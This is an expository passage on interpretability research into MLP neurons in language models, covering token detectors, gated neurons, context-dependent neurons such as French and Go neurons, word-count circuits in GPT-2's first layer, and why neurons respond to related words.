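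*Alphabet neurons*, a subclass, each fire most strongly on the token for a single letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with that letter. At least one universal alphabet neuron was found for 18 of the 26 letters. An alphabet neuron may be entirely token-selective and still fail the OPT test, because far more than five tokens could activate it. The OPT count therefore leaves out neurons that respond to a property shared by many tokens.

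It is not obvious why a model would learn unigram neurons in its first layer. If a neuron's output there depends only on the current token, training could have added that output vector directly to the token's embedding. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the embeddings do not hold all the relevant information about a token, and that the model uses neurons to build an "extended" embedding with more capacity.

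Their evidence is that many unigram neurons have near-duplicates that differ in detail. For example, "an" can be a whole word, the start of "anagram" or the middle of "gigantism", and neurons for the same unigram sometimes responded differently to these cases. But part of that difference may come from context. If the word "an" and the start of "anagram" are the same token, a left-to-right model has not yet read the text that distinguishes them, so a neuron that separates them must be using the earlier text. That would make it a token-in-context neuron, which a row of a table could not replace.

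Two features of the architecture could also help explain the puzzle, though neither study tests them. First, GPT-2 uses the same table to represent input tokens and to score predictions. Changing the row for "dog" therefore affects how readily the model predicts "dog" anywhere, while a detector acts only where "dog" has just occurred. Second, a detector in a later layer can act after earlier layers have used the token. This timing would make sense for the subtraction in OPT, since removing the current token's signal at the start would leave the model without information about that token.

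*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that zeroing all the non-universal neurons changed the model's predictions very little, unlike zeroing the universal ones. The result is surprising, but it doesn't show whether the model needs token detectors in particular, because the universal neurons also include other types, such as those that respond to position or grammar.

### Variants, split words and neighbours

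Most detectors in OPT respond to several forms of one word. The "weather" neuron fires on the word whether or not it is capitalized or has a space in front. A "school" neuron in layer 10 also fires on "schools", "schooling" and the fragment "chool". Another neuron in the same layer fires on "he", "him" and "himself", with several variations in capitalization and spacing.

One test of whether such a set amounts to a concept is whether meaning best predicts its members. Spelling is enough to explain "dog", "Dog" and "dogs". If a neuron also fired on "puppy" and "hound" but not on "dogma", only meaning would explain the set. By this standard the "school" neuron detects a word, since its list includes "schooling" but neither "college" nor "pupil". The "he" neuron is harder to classify, because spelling explains "he" and "him" poorly, but a detector for the concept of a male person should also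 include "his", which is missing. The four tokens this neuron suppresses most are all forms of "his", perhaps because "his" rarely comes straight after "he" or "him". Grammar therefore seems to explain this set better than meaning does.

The boundary between detecting a word and detecting a concept is not sharp. In the table of invented numbers, the neuron responds only to "dog" when its bias is −8. Raising the bias to −3, with the same input weights, makes it respond to "dog", "dogs" and sometimes "puppy". A neuron can therefore seem to detect a concept rather than a word only because its threshold is lower.

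Words that span several tokens cause a different problem. Suppose a tokenizer splits "leash" into "le" and "ash". The token "le" can also begin other words, and "ash" also appears in "volcanic ash". A "leash" detector has to combine the embedding of "ash" with information that attention has moved from "le", and its threshold must be high enough that neither activates it alone. Such a neuron is a pure word detector, but it is also a token-in-context neuron, which it would not be if the tokenizer kept "leash" whole. The tokenizer therefore partly determines how much a neuron relies on the current token and how much on context.

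The OPT test also allows some response to related words. Suppose a sample contains 80 occurrences of "puppy", and a neuron fires on 40 of them and 960 times on "dog". The neuron would pass as a detector of "dog", which accounts for 96% of its firings, even though it fires on half the occurrences of "puppy". Because the test counts firings without measuring their strength, it would also pass a neuron that fired almost only on "dog" but whose activation on that token varied tenfold, largely depending on the earlier text.

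### Gated models

OPT and GPT-2 are old designs. According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on sparser MLP blocks, gated neurons have largely replaced ReLU and GELU, the smooth function that GPT-2 uses. Qwen3 and Mistral, for example, use gated neurons. A gated neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so applying the OPT test to these models requires first defining when a neuron counts as "on".

Some gated models, such as OLMo, have no bias terms, so a token detector in them cannot use a negative bias to avoid activating on other tokens. But a gated neuron has two input vectors, and Gerstner and Schütze show how these could partly replace the bias. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with these two input vectors has a strongly positive activation only where both dot products are positive, which is a quarter of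 the plane instead of half. Gerstner and Schütze call this *double checking*. In the 12 gated models they studied, the two input vectors of most neurons were close to perpendicular, and several neurons that they examined closely used both vectors to check for one word.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, suggest a way to treat gated neurons more like the older kind. When $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is large and positive, the function $g$ leaves it almost unchanged, and the activation is close to a plain product, which one can rewrite as a difference of squares:

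$$(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big[\big((w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{in}}) \cdot x\big)^2 - \big((w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{in}}) \cdot x\big)^2\Big]$$

Strong positive activations are therefore associated with the sum of the two vectors, and strong negative ones with their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for each sign, and at each position treat only the 50 or so strongest units in a layer as active. In principle, one gated neuron could detect one token with its positive activations and an unrelated token with its negative ones.

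This rule is more lenient than the one for OPT, which counted every activation above zero. In an automated test on one model, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of learned features, but that the neurons did worse when weaker activations were included. A gated neuron could therefore look like a pure token detector in its strongest activations but respond more weakly to much else.

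They also ran an experiment similar to a search for detectors, using 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. For each phrase, they selected neurons whose activations predicted it very well, with an average score of 0.988 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the selected neurons fired most strongly on the phrase in close to 0% of cases, so they respond to the phrase but more strongly to something else. Features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP block with a larger set of units, peaked on the right phrase 75.6% of the time.

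Gemma 4 26B-A4B did best, at 20.1%. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP block into many smaller ones and uses only a few of them for any token. It has about 92,000 neurons per layer, compared with at most 21,504 in the study's ordinary models. More neurons leave more room for dedicated ones, which is consistent with larger OPT models having more detectors. However, the experiment used two-word phrases, so it does not show how many neurons detect single tokens.

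Evidence from weights suggests that many gated neurons respond to several groups of tokens rather than to one word. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, took 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They searched for directions close to a neuron's weights that act strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the rest, and generally found more than one per neuron. They then had a language model describe each direction and write texts that fitted the description. For 46% to 71% of the directions, depending on the layer, these texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. This suggests that the directions help predict when the neurons fire.

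Gated models may also remove the current token's signal differently. In OPT, early detectors tend to subtract what they detect. Gerstner and Schütze found that in the early-middle layers of all 12 gated models, neurons more often add a direction similar to one they read, and that subtraction becomes more common towards the end of the network. This does not directly contradict the OPT result, because the study compared the input and output weights of all neurons without picking out token detectors. A few thousand subtracting detectors could therefore go unnoticed. Gerstner and Schütze still take the result as a reason to doubt that findings from OPT and GPT-2 carry over to gated models.

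None of these studies includes a count of token detectors in a gated model, and there seems to be no other published count to compare with the 5,351 in OPT. To produce one, researchers would need to run the 95% test separately on positive and negative activations. They would also need to use several thresholds, because a neuron that passes at a high threshold may fail at a lower one.

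## Neurons that respond to the surrounding text

The earlier text makes almost no difference to a token detector. At the other extreme, some neurons stay active through an entire French document, whatever the current word is. Many neurons lie in between. Some depend on one neighbouring word, others on a clause or a whole page.

### One token in one kind of text

The token "die" is a verb in English and a common function word in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Researchers have found a small family of early-layer neurons that fire on it, one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. None of them fires on the English verb. Similar neurons exist for the character "<", which has different roles in Python code, web markup and chat logs.

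These are almost pure token-in-context neurons. Like neuron C in the earlier table, they respond only when the right token appears in the right text. Distinguishing the German article "die" from the English verb helps with prediction, because a noun often follows the article but rarely follows the verb. The embedding alone can't distinguish them, since every "die" starts from the same row of the embedding table.

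A neuron may fire on only one token and still depend on a lot of the surrounding text. Dutch and Afrikaans share much of their vocabulary, so one or two neighbouring words may not be enough to tell them apart, and a neuron that distinguishes them probably depends on text from further back.

Top examples alone can make an ordinary token detector look like a token-in-context neuron. Geva and colleagues list a neuron in layer 6 whose most strongly activating prefixes an annotator described as military text ending in "base" or "bases". One of them is about bombers flying missions to Japanese bases. But "bases" in an encyclopedia often means military bases, so a neuron that fires on the word in any context could have similar top examples. Telling the two apart would require measuring the neuron's activation on "base" in an article about chemistry or baseball.

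Grammar can also supply the context. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that fires on "and", "but" and "also" in the middle of a clause and is silent at clause boundaries. However, the neuron fires on 88.4% of all tokens in a sample of 512,000, so it would fire on most occurrences of "and" even if it did not respond to that word specifically. Its silence is more informative, so "off at clause boundaries" would be a better label.

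Even the 88.4% figure needs some care, because Balogh counts a neuron as firing if its activation is more than 0.1 from zero in either direction. GPT-2's nonlinearity, GELU, returns values below −0.1 for inputs between about −1.5 and −0.25, so some of the activations counted as firing may be slightly negative.

The relevant context could also be as small as one comma. An "and" that opens a new clause often follows a comma, while the one in "bread and butter" does not. At least one GPT-2 model has a neuron that tracks whether the previous token contains a comma. Comparing responses to "and" with and without a preceding comma, both within clauses and at clause boundaries, would separate the effect of grammar from that of punctuation. Balogh's evidence comes from one model and only from encyclopedia text.

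### Compounds such as "social security"

"Social security" is two tokens, and its meaning is hard to guess from the separate meanings of "social" and "security". A neuron that represents the compound has to fire on "security" only when "social" comes just before it.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for such neurons with *sparse probes*. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from a model's activations. A sparse probe can use only $k$ neurons, so with $k = 1$ it picks out the single neuron that best predicts the property. The study probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Even the largest was less than a tenth the size of the leading models of 2023.

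Pythia runs attention and the MLP block in parallel within each layer, so its first MLP block receives no information from the surrounding tokens. A neuron that responds to the phrase "social security" can therefore appear only from the second layer on.

For each of 21 compounds, such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fire on the compound but not on pairs that share only one of its words, such as "social media" or "national security". They found many single neurons that distinguished the compound from these pairs almost perfectly. When they tested the same neurons on a much wider range of text, the neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

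One neuron in the smallest model fires on "factors" in "prime factors" and also in the phrase "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Labelling it a detector for a piece of German spelling, based only on those 20 examples, or "prime factors", based only on the probe, would have missed most of what it responds to.

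The model can still recover the compound by adding the outputs of several such neurons. Suppose each of three neurons outputs 3 on "social security" and 6 on several hundred other phrases, and no other phrase activates more than one of them. No single neuron identifies "social security", since each responds twice as strongly to other phrases. But their sum is 9 on "social security" and at most 6 on anything else, so a threshold of 8 separates it from the rest. In the real model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose sum separated "social security" from nearly all other token combinations they observed.

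This is superposition, and it suits word pairs unusually well because only one pair of tokens can end at any given position. "Social security" and "prime factors", for example, are never active at the same position, so they cannot interfere with each other directly. A layer can therefore represent far more pairs than it has neurons.

An idealised version of this scheme requires large input weights and large negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found that combination mostly in the early layers and took it as further evidence that those layers store word pairs in this way. However, a neuron dedicated to detecting a single token needs the same combination, which weakens this evidence. The weights suggest that early neurons have high thresholds, but they do not show how many phrases activate each neuron.

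### French, Go code and patents

Gurnee and colleagues guessed that a property of a whole passage, such as its language, might be important enough to have a neuron of its own. French text is French at every token, so if the neuron for French also responded to other properties, the interference would last as long as the passage. Such properties can also occur together, unlike two word pairs at the same position.

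Researchers looked for neurons that respond to the surrounding text in parliamentary speeches in different European languages, source files in different programming languages, and documents from different parts of Pythia's training data. For each passage, they averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens. They then trained probes to predict the passage's language, programming language or part of the training data from a single neuron's average. They found neurons for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents, along with 21 other examples.

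A neuron that fires strongly only on French nouns may have the same average activation over a passage as one that fires moderately on every French word. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also recorded the activation at each token. The neurons they had picked were active on nearly all tokens in the matching context and on few others.

Gurnee and colleagues also held the token fixed and varied the context, as a test of context selectivity requires. One neuron in the model with a billion parameters fires on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. The researchers suggest that neurons like this help the model treat the same token differently in different contexts, much as the "die" neurons do.

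To test whether the models use these neurons, the study set one neuron at a time to zero throughout every text. The model's predictions became clearly worse in the matching context and hardly changed elsewhere. For French text, the average loss (the measure of prediction error that training minimises) rose by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

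Setting a French neuron to zero changes very little in English text because the neuron is already close to zero there. The lack of damage outside French text therefore mostly repeats what the activations already showed, and the damage inside French text is the more important evidence. That damage is small in the largest model, which has at least two possible explanations. Other neurons may do the same job, or a larger model may divide "French" among several more specific neurons. Gurnee and colleagues saw signs of such splitting in other properties, but ablating one neuron at a time cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

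The French neuron also fires in text that is not French, on French names and other tokens strongly linked to France. Many of the code neurons switch off inside comments, where programmers write ordinary sentences. Gurnee and colleagues think these exceptions leave the neurons' main roles intact, but also take them as a sign that human categories may not match the model's.

Token and context both add to a neuron's input, which may explain the response to French names. At an ordinary French word, most of the input might come from the surrounding French. A French surname in an English article has no French text around it, but its own embedding could be enough to activate the neuron. In that case the neuron has some token selectivity as well as context selectivity, and "French" would describe evidence that both the token and the context can provide. It is hard to say whether that evidence concerns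 the language or the country, because the two nearly always occur together.

In the same study, Gurnee and colleagues found a second example of this confusion in neurons that seemed to fire on the names of athletes in particular sports. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to anything connected with the sport. The exception was the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

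Proving that a neuron responds only to French is even harder. Gurnee and colleagues say this would require a definition of French and a search through billions of tokens, because a random sample would probably miss a rare second trigger. In one of their examples, a neuron identified the titles of research papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1 on the probe's balanced data. But titles made up less than half of what activated it in raw counts, and most of the rest were section headings.

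### Removing the first or last token

The French neuron raises the question of where in a network context starts to affect neurons more than the current token does. To investigate this, Geva and colleagues took 100 neurons from each of their model's 16 layers and, for each neuron, the 50 prefixes that activated it most. They removed the first token, the last token or a random token from each prefix and measured how much the activation changed.

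Removing the last token generally affected a neuron's response more than removing the first, but removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This agrees with the patterns the study's annotators identified. In layers 1 to 9, most were what the study calls shallow patterns, often a shared last word. For example, the prefixes that most strongly activate one neuron in layer 1 all end in "substitutes", whether the text is about football or the army. From layer 10 on, the prefixes more often share a topic or a relation. One neuron in layer 13 responds to time ranges, and its prefixes end in tokens as different as "7", "until" and "to".

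Removing the last token changes the current token as well as the context. If "base" is removed from "attacked the Australian base", the activation is measured at "Australian" instead, so the test compares activations at two neighbouring tokens. A small drop means that the neuron was already active one token earlier, as a neuron for military subjects would be. A large drop could come from either a pure token detector or a token-in-context neuron, and the test cannot distinguish them.

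The test also starts from each neuron's 50 strongest prefixes, where almost any change is likely to lower the activation. The comparison between first, last and random tokens is fair because all three start from the same examples, but the drop could be quite different in size on ordinary text. Geva and colleagues split their data into sentences, so the test could not detect a neuron that depends on several paragraphs of context.

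### From attention heads to a weighted sum

These results suggest that context matters more in later layers, but even neurons in the first layer can respond to the general character of the text. Gibson found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and worked out from the weights how they do this.

The starting point is a single attention head in the first layer. Its weight on an earlier position depends on two things, where that position is and which token stands there. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, so the two can be separated approximately, and the weight on position $i$ becomes

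$$\alpha_i = \frac{p_i\, g(x_i)}{D}, \qquad D = \sum_j p_j\, g(x_j)$$

Here $p_i$ is the *positional kernel*, the weight that position $i$ would get if every token were the same, and it sums to one over all positions. The factor $g(x_i)$ is large for tokens that get extra weight from the head regardless of position. $D$ is the softmax denominator, which makes the weights sum to one. The separation is approximate because a normalisation step mixes token and position, but the error typically misplaces only about 5% of a head's attention.

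The denominator $D$ makes attention hard to analyse. It depends on every token in the text so far, so changing one word changes the weight on all the others. But $D$ is an average of $g$ over the text, weighted by the kernel. If the kernel covers hundreds of tokens, changing a few of them hardly changes the average.

A rough calculation shows that $D$ varies less when the kernel is wider. If the kernel spreads evenly over $m$ independent tokens, the standard deviation of $D$ is that of $g$ divided by $\sqrt{m}$, so it is half that of $g$ for a head that covers 4 tokens and a twentieth for one that covers 400. Tokens in real text are not independent, so Gibson also measured the denominators directly in 1,000 web texts. They stayed fairly close to a central value for heads with a broad kernel and only a weak dependence on the token.

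If $D$ is roughly constant, one can replace it with a fixed number. The head's effect on a neuron is then a plain sum. Let $v(t)$ be the vector that the head passes on from a token $t$, and $w$ the neuron's input weights. The head contributes

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, w \cdot v(x_i) \;\approx\; \sum_i p_i\, \frac{g(x_i)\; w \cdot v(x_i)}{D}$$

Apart from $p_i$, each term now depends only on the token at position $i$. What the other tokens are no longer matters.

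Six of the twelve heads in the first layer (numbers 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) have broad kernels that decline slowly with distance. The six kernels are so alike that Gibson replaces them with a single median kernel. The contributions of all six heads then combine into what Gibson calls the *contextual circuit*:

$$\sum_i p_i\, r(x_i), \qquad r(t) = \sum_h \frac{g_h(t)\; w \cdot v_h(t)}{D_h}$$

This omits a scaling factor from the normalisation step. The function $r$ gives each token in the vocabulary one rating for the neuron. A token with a positive rating raises the neuron's input wherever it appears in the recent text, and a token with a negative rating lowers it.

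The current token still has some influence because $g$ and $D$ depend on it. Gibson removes this influence by always putting the same token, "the", at the current position, and by working at the middle of GPT-2's context window. "The" is a sensible choice because it occurs in nearly every kind of English text. Since only one token is used, the ratings measure context selectivity at "the" and not how strongly the neuron responds to other current tokens.

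Gibson calculated every neuron's ratings from the weights and six denominators, which came from one ordinary *calibration text*. To find the neurons that depend most on context, Gibson kept those whose 20th-largest rating, ignoring signs, exceeded 5. At least 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons passed this threshold.

Most of the selected neurons have recognisable topics. The highest-rated tokens for one neuron include "universe", "spacecraft", "Jupiter" and "telescope". Others respond to religion, computer code, American football or food. Some lists consist of rare, malformed tokens, and Gibson left out several neurons whose lists reflect offensive stereotypes. The published labels came from DeepSeek R1, a language model instructed to drop neurons that looked meaningless, so the published list is tidier than the full set.

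### Neuron 704

Neuron 704 has high ratings for tokens typical of British and Australian text and low ones for tokens typical of American text. (An appendix to the paper gives the same list of tokens under the double number 300/704.) These are some of the 50 highest and 50 lowest:

| Kind of token | Push the neuron up | Push the neuron down |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | favour, colour, centre, defence, organisation | favor, color, center, defense, organization |
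| Vocabulary | whilst, keen | gotten, mom, folks, downtown |
| Places and institutions | UK, London, Melbourne, BBC, NHS, MPs | Texas, Oregon, Iowa, GOP, baseball |
| Word fragments | recogn, emphas, organis, isation | izes, izations |

The three highest-rated tokens are "pract", "foc" and "recogn", which don't look British. Their high ratings are probably due to how the tokenizer splits words. "Recognize" is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary and appears in the American list. If "recognise" is not a single token, the tokenizer has to split it, and "recogn" becomes a sign that the word has a British spelling.

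A single word has little effect. If the kernel were spread evenly over 100 tokens, a token with a rating of 5 would add only 0.05 to the neuron's input. The neuron needs many such tokens to activate, and Gibson compares this to a naive Bayes classifier, which was used in early spam filters. It scores each word by how much more often it occurs in one class of text than in the other, then adds up the scores, ignoring word order.

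These six heads in effect give neuron 704 a weighted word count, so "responds to context" can mean something quite modest. Reversing the order of the last hundred words would turn most prose into nonsense but would change the sum only slightly, through the positional weights. The word "London" adds the same amount whether its sentence affirms or denies a connection with London.

This also makes the neuron's label doubtful. Gibson calls it "Commonwealth vs American English", but the ratings mix spelling with subject matter. In 100 tokens, an American newspaper's report on British politics might contain "British" and "London" six times in total, and "favor" and "defense" twice in total. If each rating were 10 in size and the kernel weighted all tokens equally, the sum would be $(60 - 20)/100 = 0.4$, so a text in American English would push the neuron towards "Commonwealth English". DeepSeek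 R1, given the same 50 top tokens, called the neuron "UK Culture and Governance", which would suit this case better. The top tokens also include "Dublin" and the euro sign, neither of which belongs to the Commonwealth.

Testing the neuron on American-spelled articles about Britain and British-spelled articles about the United States could distinguish between the two labels. Only the British-spelled articles should raise the neuron's activation if spelling dominates, and only the articles about Britain should if subject matter dominates.

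Neuron 704 did not fire on the calibration text, so that text supplied only the six denominators, and Gibson found the neuron without first seeing any example that activates it. This avoids a common problem with top examples, where a pattern may come from the collection of texts rather than from the neuron. But the names still come from reading a list of words, which can suggest a broader or narrower concept than the neuron's input supports.

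### How accurate the word count is

To check the approximation, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 web texts, with "the" inserted as the current token, and recorded the six heads' actual contributions to each selected neuron. The median correlation between these contributions and the weighted sum was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%.

Some of that error is systematic. Heads 0, 6 and 8 give extra weight to very common words such as "the" and "of", so their denominators shift when a text has unusually many or few of them. The Bible is such a text, and the weighted sum for a neuron that responds to religious writing was consistently too low on the Bible. Program code has a similar effect on heads 6 and 8. Gibson suggests calibrating on the same kind of text as the one under study.

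The test also covers only part of each neuron's input. The other six heads, the current token's embedding and the bias contribute too, and the nonlinearity is applied after all of them. A topic neuron with a strongly negative bias could therefore still be a token-in-context neuron, even though its context part is a simple word count. The "die" neurons could work this way, with the ratings supplying the language and the embedding supplying the token.

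It is also unclear how many models have such circuits. Gibson studied only GPT-2 Small in detail. Pythia, Llama and many other models use *rotary* position encoding, which rotates a head's vectors by an angle that depends on position. In these models, how much more weight a head gives to one token than another can change with position, so position and token no longer separate into two factors.

A more basic limit is that the sum a head computes is roughly a word count only in the first layer, where what it passes on from "London" depends on that token and, slightly, on its position. From the second layer on, the vector at "London" already contains information from the words before it, so the vector for "not in London" can differ from the one for "in London", and a neuron that reads the sum could respond to how the words combine. This may matter little for the French neuron, since word counts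 are usually enough to recognise French. A neuron for a relation such as "part of", which Geva and colleagues found in layer 10, probably depends on more than word counts. Shuffling the earlier words would help to tell such neurons apart, because a neuron that counts words should keep most of its activation, while one that depends on how they combine should lose much of it.

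## Why related words activate a neuron when the headword is missing

A neuron labelled "dog" might fire on "leash" in *She hung the leash on a hook beside the kennel* for at least six reasons. The label may be too narrow. "Leash" may share part of its embedding with "dog". Attention may have brought in information about other pet words from earlier in the text. The neuron may help predict "dog" as the next word. Another neuron may now respond to "dog" itself in its place. Or the overlap may be an accident. Several of these can be true of one neuron, because some concern the source of its input, others the effect of its output, and one the label people gave it.

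### Similarity and association

Two words are *similar* when they refer to the same kind of thing, as "puppy" and "dog" do. They are *associated* when the things they refer to tend to go together. "Leash" is associated with "dog" but not similar to it. Many pairs, such as "cat" and "dog", are both, but some are mainly one or the other. "Jackal" is similar to "dog" but only weakly associated with it, since jackals seldom appear in texts about pets.

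Similar words, such as "dog" and "puppy", fit the same slots in a sentence, so much the same words follow them. A model that predicts the next token therefore predicts better if it gives them similar vectors. The word "leash" is related to "dog" but not similar to it, and different words follow it, so a vector very close to that of "dog" would make some predictions worse. But "leash" also indicates the topic, and a model could use that to assign higher probability to "dog", "walk" or "vet" later in the text.

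A neuron that fires on "puppy" and "jackal" but not on "leash" seems to respond to similarity, while one that fires on "leash" and "vet" but not on "jackal" seems to respond to association. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which synonyms produced more similar activations than words that merely occur in the same contexts. Similarity may therefore matter more overall, but a single neuron could still respond mainly to association.

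### A label that is too narrow

The neuron may respond to a wider category than its label suggests, such as anything to do with keeping pets. Someone may have labeled it "dog" because the first few examples happened to feature dogs. The neuron would then respond to "leash" because the word belongs to the category as much as "dog" does.

A neuron's label can easily be too narrow if the available texts don't show everything that activates the neuron. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) give an example in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. They trained a small recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time, on 566,435 image captions and examined its "race" neuron. This neuron was an output unit, not an MLP neuron in a transformer, and its activation was the network's score for "race" as the next word. Of all the five-word sequences in the captions, "finish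 line at a horse" activated it most, which suggests a unit for horse racing.

Poerner and colleagues then constructed an input instead of searching for one. Their method spreads probability over the whole vocabulary at each of five positions and repeatedly adjusts these probabilities to raise the activation. Slowly lowering a setting called the temperature pushes each position towards a single word. For the "race" neuron, this produced "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (the misspellings are in the model's dictionary). The activation was 13.32, compared with 9.45 for the best sequence in the captions. The neuron therefore responds to motorbike racing as well as horse racing. One photograph seldom shows both, which may be why the caption search found only the horses.

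Constructed inputs also beat the caption search on average across 160 randomly chosen output units. But they are strings of words that nobody would write, so they show what could activate a neuron but not what usually does. A neuron might respond to a combination of words that never occurs in real text, so the model would never use that response.

The larger weakness of this explanation is that we can always widen a label after seeing what the neuron fires on. If the "dog" neuron fires on "leash", we can call it a pet neuron. If it then fires on "saddle", we can call it a neuron for animals and their equipment. A wider label explains something only if it correctly predicts new cases, including words on which the neuron doesn't fire. Even then, the label doesn't show how the network produces the response.

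### A shared direction in the embeddings

If the embeddings of "dog", "puppy" and "leash" all have a sizeable component along a "pet" direction, a neuron that reads this direction can fire on all three, regardless of the text before them. The "dog" detector in the earlier example sometimes responded to "puppy" in this way when its threshold was low.

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared the embeddings of all pairs of tokens in dozens of open models. In one large class of models, mostly those with longer vectors, the cosine similarity of two tokens is nearly always close to zero. The exceptions are related pairs, many of them variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", whose embeddings lie close together. "Cat" and "dog" are less similar. Guha speculates that the embeddings of such words point partly towards a shared direction, such as "animal", rather than directly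 towards each other.

If Guha is right, two words can share a direction that matters to a neuron and still have a low cosine similarity. Suppose two embeddings of length one each have a component $c$ along the pet direction $p$ and have nothing else in common:

$$e_{\text{dog}} \cdot e_{\text{leash}} = c^2, \qquad p \cdot e_{\text{dog}} = p \cdot e_{\text{leash}} = c$$

With $c = 0.3$, the cosine similarity of the two words is only 0.09, which is about Guha's threshold between meaningful and incidental similarity in most of these models. But a neuron that reads $p$ receives 0.3 from each word. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the component of a random vector along $p$ is typically about 0.016, so the neuron's input easily distinguishes both words from unrelated ones. Comparing whole embeddings can therefore miss a shared direction that a single neuron detects.

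*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes what may be a case of a neuron responding to a related word. The paper traces which neurons contributed most to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answer when the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One was a first-layer neuron whose automatic description was "primarily Houston", although the question never mentions Houston. The paper places it in a small "Dallas" group with another neuron that responds to various Texas locations. Multiplying the activations of both by a constant changed the model's top answer, so at least one of them affects the answer. Dallas and Houston are both similar and associated, and either relation could have given their embeddings something in common. But the automatic description may be too narrow, which would explain the case equally well.

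### What the GPT-2 XL studies found

If shared directions explain most responses to related words, one might expect tokens that activate a neuron to a similar degree to have similar meanings. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neuropsychology of AI*, using the 6,400 neurons in each of the first two layers of GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation, ranked them by activation, and measured the cosine similarity between each token's embedding and the next one's. They chose so many tokens because they thought labels based on only the few strongest text samples describe a small part of what a neuron responds to.

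The similarities between neighbouring tokens averaged only 0.38 in the first layer and 0.42 in the second. Even when two neighbours had the same average activation to two decimal places, their similarity averaged 0.375 in the first layer and 0.406 in the second, no higher than for neighbours in general. For example, one neuron in the second layer responds equally to "alcohol" and "sweets", but also to "tobacco" and "Croatia", and to "vanilla" and "Switzerland".

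A mean cosine similarity of 0.38 is hard to interpret, though, without knowing how similar two random tokens are. Pichat and colleagues compared the values with 0.5, the midpoint between no similarity and identity, but the similarity between random tokens would be a better baseline. Guha found that models that use one table for both input tokens and predictions, as GPT-2 does, often have embeddings that point in roughly the same direction. In many such models, two random tokens have a similarity well above zero, so 0.38 could be close to chance or well above it. Three other embedding models gave means between 0.53 and 0.59 for the same pairs, so the value also depends on the choice of embeddings.

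The test also requires more similarity than a shared direction implies. A neuron's activation depends on a token's component along one direction, while cosine similarity depends on all 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL's embeddings. "Puppy" and "leash" could have the same pet component, and so the same activation, but differ in everything else. Pichat and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the original embedding space differs from the one a neuron's weights create.

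Later results from the same group are more favourable to the idea. In *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) report a "tenuous" link between activation and meaning, found only for tokens with very high activations. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, the group's summary, describes the same trend across several studies. When tokens are ranked by activation, neighbouring tokens tend to become more similar as their activations rise, while those with moderately strong activations can have very different meanings.

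They explain this by supposing that a neuron combines several narrower categories from the layer below. A token with a moderate activation may fit just one of these categories, while the strongest tokens fit several. Suppose a neuron adds two unrelated components. Tokens with components (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give an activation of 2, although they share neither component. A token that gives 4 might have components (2, 2), and two such tokens share both. The strongest tokens would then resemble each other more than the moderate ones do, provided that few tokens reach 4 through one component alone.

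For the "dog" neuron, a strong response to "puppy" would therefore be fairly good evidence of a similar meaning, but a moderate response to "leash" would not, because "leash" might fit only one of the neuron's categories, or one that has little to do with dogs. These studies don't rule out shared directions, but they make it risky to assume one whenever a neuron responds to two words. They also cover only two early layers of a model from 2019, and they average each token's activation over all its contexts, which hides any effect of the surrounding text.

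### Related words gathered by attention

In running text, a neuron's response to "leash" may depend more on the preceding words than on "leash" itself. A text about dogs usually contains several pet words, and the information attention carries forward from them can activate a neuron even if none of them is "dog". This happens in first-layer neurons that respond to a weighted count of topic words, like those in Gibson's contextual circuit.

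An invented example shows how token and context combine. Ignore normalisation, and suppose that a neuron reads the pet component of the vector at the current position, subtracts 1.5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The embedding of "dog" has a pet component of 3, that of "leash" has 2, and that of "the" has 0. Now let four related words, say "puppy", "kennel", "collar" and "vet", come earlier in the text, each with a component of 2.5. Attention gives each a weight of 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 goes to words that have nothing to do with pets. The four words together add

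$$4 \times 0.2 \times 2.5 = 2$$

to whatever the current token contributes.

| Current token | Earlier text | From the token | From the context | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | none | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "leash" | none | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "the" | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "the" | four related words | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| "leash" | four related words | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
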